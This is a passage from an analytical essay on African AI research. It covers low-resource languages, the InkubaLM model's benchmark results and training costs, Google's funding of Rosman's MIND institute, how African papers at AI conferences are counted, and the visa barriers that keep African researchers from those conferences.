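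The number of speakers doesn't explain these differences. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), which Rosman wrote with Lelapa's Atnafu Tonja and others, traces the shortage largely to politics and money. Kenya, for example, kept English for formal purposes after independence and made Kiswahili the national language, so most of the country's digital text is in those two. Its 2010 constitution gave more weight to other languages, but too little funding followed. Many speakers also lack devices for writing online. Some languages have no standard spelling, so the same word appears in several forms.

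The paper is mainly about the term "low-resource", which researchers use for languages like these. Rosman and the other authors closely read 150 papers and found that the term could refer to four things: political and economic disadvantage, a lack of people or devices, a lack of data and software, or a community's lack of say over what others build for it. They argue that researchers should state which one they mean, because the remedies differ. Cherokee has quite good digital support but only about 2,000 speakers, so it needs new speakers more than another dataset. isiZulu has millions of speakers and would benefit from more labelled data. Lelapa AI says the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology.

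Giving communities more say can also leave researchers with less data. In one project that the paper cites, speakers of Kanien'kéha, an Indigenous North American language, said it would be inappropriate to use recordings of people who had died. This left the researchers with about three and a half of the 24 hours of speech. South Africa's privacy law creates a similar trade-off. One of the GSMA's interviewees said people's right to withdraw their data can make a research dataset less reliable. Rosman has praised that law, but I don't see how he could have both the strongest protection and the most data.

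The title refers to Zeno's story of Achilles, who can never catch a tortoise with a head start because it has always moved on by the time he reaches its last position. Rosman and his co-authors warn that neglected languages likewise never catch up with English when researchers repeat for them what was already done for English. The warning is awkward for Lelapa, which released a small version of an English-style language model in the same year.

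### What InkubaLM can do

InkubaLM has about 0.4 billion parameters. Lelapa trained it from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens, mostly in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa, with some English and French. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many. Tonja and colleagues reported that InkubaLM was better than many larger models at sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and comparable to much larger ones on harder tests.

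The second result is less impressive than it sounds. Buzaaba and colleagues later tested several models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Random guessing scores about 25% on it.

| Model | Parameters | isiZulu | Swahili | Average, 16 African languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 0.4 billion | 24.2% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 30.4% | 34.6% | 30.0% | 61.4% |
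| Lugha-Llama-edu | 8 billion | 37.2% | 39.2% | 34.3% | 66.6% |

InkubaLM scored no better than guessing, even in the languages Lelapa trained it on. Llama scored only slightly better than guessing in most African languages, so a small model could match it without having learned much. The tests also differed, because Tonja and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, while Buzaaba and colleagues gave them five, which usually helps larger models more.

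All these models are from 2024 or early 2025. The best closed models of late 2026 are far stronger in general and probably do much better in isiZulu and Swahili. I'm less confident about isiNdebele, because models have so little text in it to learn from.

The comparison also counts against Rosman's preference for building from scratch. He told TechCentral that in many cases he wants AI "built to purpose from the ground up", not layered on someone else's technology. Lelapa used eight A100 chips for 16 days, or about 3,070 chip-hours. Buzaaba and colleagues adapted Llama in 355 chip-hours, though on newer and faster H100 chips, and got a much better model. This was possible only because Meta had already paid for the original training.

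They also found that a foreign model could help with the shortage of text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate educational web pages from English into Swahili, and mixed the result with existing Swahili text. A model trained on this mixture scored 46.0% on the Swahili questions, compared with 41.0% when trained on the existing text alone. This is cheap, but it works only for languages that GPT-4o already translates well, and the translated text reflects what English speakers chose to write about.

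InkubaLM's one remaining practical advantage is its small size. Buzaaba and colleagues concede that an 8-billion-parameter model takes too much computing power to run on most consumer hardware. Lelapa held a contest to make InkubaLM even smaller, and Stefan Strydom of South Africa got it down to 40 million parameters, about a tenth of the original, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. All five winners were African. A model that small could suit a cheap phone if someone trains it well for a particular task.

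Lelapa trained InkubaLM on Google's cloud, in a data centre in Southeast Asia, which also shows how hard it is to be independent.

### Can Google pay for independence?

Google also funds MIND. In early September 2025, TechCentral reported that the company had just announced a US$1 million grant, which Rosman planned to spend on more academics, students and projects. MyBroadband puts the grant at R16.5 million and dates it to 2024. 2025 is more likely, because TechCentral was reporting that week's news, and in February 2025 Rosman still described the Google partnership as in its very early stages.

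A million dollars is more than eight times what the first Deep Learning Indaba cost. It makes a real difference to an institute that spends its money on people and seed grants, and it costs Google almost nothing. Google's influence on African universities extends beyond MIND. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* that lecturers from five South African universities joined a programme to teach advanced AI in November 2026, funded by Google's charitable arm.

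Whether this undermines Rosman's aim depends on what independence means. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from a South African foreign-policy institute, defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies rather than have them imposed. By that standard, MIND can take Google's money as long as it could manage without it. Support from the university and IBM helps, but IBM is also an American company. The long-term grants Rosman wants from the South African government and local industry would do more for MIND's independence than a second foreign sponsor.

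If one of the projects Rosman is funding produces a much cheaper way to train AI, Google will be among the companies best placed to use it, and it may also offer the researchers jobs. That is probably a larger risk than Google telling MIND's fellows what to study, since the projects are too strange for most companies to plan in advance.

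## What keeps African researchers from an equal place in global AI research?

Suppose a researcher in Kampala invents a better way to train neural networks. To get credit for it abroad, she first has to get to the field's conferences, which takes an accepted paper, money for the flight and usually a visa. Once there, she may find that people expect her to talk about crop disease or Swahili. Rosman has complained mostly about these expectations, while other researchers have documented the difficulty of getting to the conferences.

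### The "African angle"

Rosman was blunt about the "African angle" in TIME's 2025 profile, which TechCentral quotes. "It's like, screw you," he said. "What's the unique American angle on AI?"

Rosman gave a calmer explanation in an interview published in February 2026 by Sidecar, an American company that teaches associations about AI. A few years earlier, he would have answered the question by listing African languages, agriculture and healthcare, because African groups had their first successes in those areas. He worries that funders will treat this short history as a guide to what Africans ought to study, which he called "boxing in".

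Rosman gave no figures on what funders pay for, so it's hard to say how narrowly they limit what African researchers work on. But even defenders of African research can take a narrow view of it. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a review from August 2026, argues against the view of Africa as a mere recipient of technology. Much of its evidence consists of applications in farming, health, education and finance, along with "Afrocentric" frameworks for AI. These are real contributions, but a mathematician at Wits who studies why neural networks learn at all would find little of her own work among them.

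Rosman argues for fundamental research by comparing AI researchers to gold prospectors. When one prospector finds gold, the others rush to dig in the same spot, where they compete with each other and leave the rest of the field unexplored. He thinks AI researchers do better as a group if some of them look elsewhere. He told Sidecar that human brains and large language models can both write poetry, and he suspects there are other ways to do it that nobody has found yet.

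This is a good argument for trying many approaches, but it doesn't show that the people trying them need to live in different places. A student in Johannesburg who reads the same papers as a student in Toronto, and hopes to publish at the same conferences, may well pursue the same ideas. Rosman answers that people with other backgrounds and problems will think of different things. That is plausible, but he gave no example of an advance in basic AI research that came about this way.

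He also told Sidecar that most people should keep applying existing models to their own data, but he wants every region to have at least some people working on AI itself. To explain why, he said that everyone would happily fund a fitness app, but the app needs GPS satellites, which work only because somebody came up with relativity.

The GPS example slightly weakens his case, because a runner in Nairobi can use GPS for free although no Kenyan discovered relativity or launched the satellites. Basic research has to happen somewhere, but a country can benefit from it without doing any. Rosman's better reason, which also underlies algorithmic sovereignty, is that a region needs its own experts to judge the tools it uses. He also thinks others won't give Africans a "seat at the table" unless Africans visibly try to compete at the highest level. The University of Edinburgh quotes him as saying,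 "if Africa's not involved in the conversation, we've got problems."

### Does Africa have an advantage of its own?

In the same interview, Rosman said African researchers should apply "our unique advantages and angles" to AI, which seems close to calling for an African angle. He has in mind the continent's 2,000 or more languages and the habit of solving problems with few resources. Its wildlife is another advantage, since elephants are easier to study in South Africa than in Switzerland, and one group at the MIND Institute studies them.

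The two positions are consistent if researchers can choose their own topics. A linguist in Nairobi has an advantage in studying Kikuyu, but that is no reason to expect a Kenyan who works on optimisation to bring Kikuyu data. In practice, the two positions conflict. A funder who hears that Africa's advantage is its languages will probably pay for language datasets, and Rosman will have helped to create the expectation he dislikes, that African researchers should work on African topics.

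The advantages also differ in strength. Local speakers are clearly better placed to work on Setswana than anyone in California, and a method that learns Setswana from very little text could help with hundreds of other languages. The case that constraints are an advantage is much weaker, because Rosman's examples are clever products rather than basic research. They include M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for paying by phone, and rural clinics with no specialist nearby, where staff went straight to a technician who could rig up a diagnostic tool. He thinks the same request in a richer country would have had to go through a hierarchy first.

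One of his interviewers, Amith Nagarajan, suggested a closer example in DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised the industry in January 2025 with a strong model trained on a budget that was modest only by the industry's standards. According to *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025), training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3 model. Lelapa trained InkubaLM with roughly 3,000. So DeepSeek used about a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta and more than 900 times as many as Lelapa, even before allowing for DeepSeek's newer chips. Engineers may become more inventive when computing power is somewhat short, but a severe shortage stops them from running the experiment at all.

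### How many papers come from Africa?

The answer depends a great deal on what counts as an African paper. Studies usually go by the institution each author lists, which shows where people work rather than where they come from. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), a study of papers at NeurIPS 2020, credited a paper to every region where at least one author worked, so its regional percentages add up to more than 100. *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024) counted each pairing of a researcher with a paper in nine leading journals and conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023) also searched authors' earlier affiliations for African institutions, to find people who had moved abroad.

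These methods can give wildly different answers. Take a paper with nine authors at Stanford and one at Wits.

| Counting method | Who used it | Result for this paper |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author at an African institution | Mohamed; *AI Ethics Statements* | One African paper |
| All authors at African institutions | Mohamed and colleagues | No African paper |
| Researcher–paper pairs | *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* | One African pair out of ten |
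| An African institution now or earlier in the author's career | *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* | At least one African author, and more if any of the nine once worked or studied in Africa |

The Deep Learning Indaba's founders used the more generous of the first two methods and still found no African paper at NeurIPS from 2006 to 2016. Their data must have included co-authors, because they counted more than 1,000 authors at American institutions in 2016, when the conference accepted fewer than 600 papers. *NIPS Authors 2006* nonetheless describes the data as covering "corresponding authors", which would normally mean one contact person per paper and would have left out any African co-authors.

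The organisers believed that two papers from 2018 were the first all-African ones. That count leaves out papers with a single African co-author, so the rise from zero to two probably understates the change.

Comparable counts for Africa alone are hard to find for later years of NeurIPS or ICML, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) mapped 3,836 first authors from NeurIPS 2024 and found them concentrated in Asia, Europe and the Americas. AI World analyzed NeurIPS 2025 and credited Chinese and American institutions with a substantial share of the authorships. The other institutions it singled out were in Abu Dhabi, Singapore and South Korea.

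Bakhtiarifard and colleagues sorted authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2006 to 2025 by the income level of the country where they worked. They found that low- and middle-income countries were clearly underrepresented, and that the distribution had become more skewed in recent years. The World Bank puts South Africa in the same income group as China, so this finding doesn't measure Africa's position specifically, but it also doesn't support the idea that poorer countries are steadily catching up.

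The growth of AI conferences makes Africa's progress harder to judge. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, about five times as many as in 2018. If the number of all-African papers had also risen fivefold, from two to ten, their share would still be about 0.2%.

In computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images, *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* identified 49 authors who worked abroad but had previously studied or worked at an African institution. Even counting them, African authors accounted for only 0.2% of the papers over ten years at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, although Africa has more than a sixth of the world's people. The method misses Africans who left before university and includes foreigners who once held a post in Africa, but correcting for that would hardly close the gap.

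It is easy to read too much into figures like these. Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* concluded from the missing NeurIPS papers that the whole continent had been absent from machine learning for a decade. Six years later, Kahira replied in effect that Africa "was never missing, we were just looking in the wrong place." Unfortunately, many employers and funders look in the same place.

### Refused visas

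When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, Canada refused visas to many of the people invited by Black in AI, a group for Black AI researchers that holds a workshop alongside the conference. The best-known figures on the refusals come from the group, but estimates differ, possibly because some include people who were still waiting for an answer when the conference began. The refusals weren't universal, since Mohamed and colleagues counted at least 35 Indaba attendees at the conference, though some of those attendees may already have been living abroad. Rosman didn't bring up visas in the Sidecar interview.

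The same thing happened a year later in Vancouver. The workshop's organisers first reported that Canada had refused 15 of 44 invitees. Refusals later rose to about 30, and Canada eventually admitted about half of those people. The later total may include people outside the original 44, so dividing 30 by 44 would not give a reliable refusal rate.

Officials said they weren't satisfied that the applicants would leave Canada at the end of their stay. Canadian rules require visitors to convince an officer of this, and officers consider factors such as savings, ties to home and previous travel. A doctoral student presenting her first paper tends to have little money and to have travelled little, so she will look like a risk even if she intends to go home. The reversals in 2019 suggest that some of the original decisions were poor, since the applicants' circumstances had hardly changed in a few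 weeks.

Officials have some reason to think AI researchers might stay, because many leave Africa for jobs abroad. But a researcher with an accepted paper can usually find a legal route to a job or a doctorate in Canada, and has a lot to lose by overstaying a conference visa.

The organisers of ICLR, the third of the leading machine-learning conferences, responded by choosing Addis Ababa for their 2020 meeting, so that African researchers could attend more easily and those from richer countries would have to deal with the visas. They moved the event online because of COVID-19, and ICLR didn't meet in Africa until 2023, in Kigali.

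Attendance at the Kigali conference suggests that visas are only part of the problem. Only 299 of more than 6,000 participants, or just under 5%, were of African origin, Akintande and Keller reported in Tech Policy Press' *AI Dialogue in Africa Signals Possibilities for Global Governance*. Some of them may have lived in Europe or America, so the number based in Africa could be lower still. Akintande and Keller blame a lack of money, and say that African governments have been increasingly unwilling to fund machine-learning research even as the number of African researchers grows.

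Rosman has seen the same problem at the Indaba, since even a conference in Africa can be thousands of kilometres and an expensive flight away for most Africans. He told Sidecar about someone who won a place at the first one, in Johannesburg, and wrote to say that it was the greatest thing that had ever happened to them, but that the ticket cost five times their father's monthly salary. The organisers had assumed no funding would be needed. After emails like this they looked for sponsors, and in the end they paid all the costs of about 60 students.

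### San Diego, Mexico City and attending online

NeurIPS 2025 met in San Diego while the American government was restricting entry for more Africans. In June 2025 it had barred most travellers from seven African countries, including Sudan, Somalia and Libya, and stopped issuing visitor and student visas to citizens of three more. The restrictions did not cover South Africa, Kenya or Nigeria, but in January 2026 the government extended them to Nigeria and several other African countries.

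The organisers also opened a second site in Mexico City, partly to help people who couldn't get American visas. It was much smaller, with 8 workshops and 6 tutorials compared with 55 and 14 in San Diego, according to the conference's fact sheet. Having fewer workshops is a loss for newcomers, who often start there. Citizens of most African countries also need a visa for Mexico, so a second site gives them another chance to attend but doesn't guarantee that they can. The same is true of the 2026 meetings of ICLR in Rio de Janeiro and ICML in Seoul, though these at least avoid the American restrictions.

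Attending online requires no visa and costs far less. It works well enough for watching talks, and some recruiting has moved online too. NeurIPS kept its careers site open until February 2026, more than two months after the conference ended. But a student watching from Lusaka won't meet a future co-author by chance between talks. Most AI conferences also require authors to attend in person if their paper is accepted, according to *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* If organisers applied such a rule strictly, visa refusals could keep out an accepted paper whose authors all needed visas.

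### Could a strong African conference take their place?

The Indaba has become more of a research conference since its early years as a summer school. For 2025 its organisers let anyone submit a full paper, even without a place at the event, and gave one author of each accepted paper a free pass, with priority for Africans. Deep Learning Indaba's *Call for Papers* (2025) promises "global visibility and academic recognition". That promise has some substance, because accepted papers appear in the same archive as ICML's.

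An archive makes a paper easy to find, but people still may not look for it, and a hiring committee in Zurich may never have heard of the Indaba. A separate venue could even strengthen the expectations Rosman objects to, if reviewers elsewhere came to think African work belongs at an African conference.

The Indaba is much better at introducing a student in Lusaka to people from Tunis and Accra who are working on the same problem, and at getting her criticism of a draft before she sends it to NeurIPS. Jade Abbott and Laura Jane Martinus followed roughly this route with their Setswana paper. For someone from a country on the American list, the Indaba may also be the only large machine-learning event they can attend in person that year.

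The Indaba has also been a model for summer schools outside Africa, and Mohamed and colleagues list examples in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and South America. The founders of the Eastern European school, who were worried about Romania losing its researchers, said the first Indaba had convinced them that such an event could work on a large scale. This is probably the clearest case of researchers elsewhere copying something Africans built in AI, and it doesn't involve data or applications.

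One way to connect the local and global systems would be to separate reviewing a paper from presenting it. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* proposes something like this, with shared reviewing and locally organised meetings. An author in Lagos could then submit to the same reviewers as an author in Boston, present in Lagos, and receive the same credit. She would still miss meeting the people who went to San Diego, so the global conferences would need to keep paying for travel and choosing countries that let Africans in. But if she were refused a visa, she would miss only the trip and could still publish the paper.
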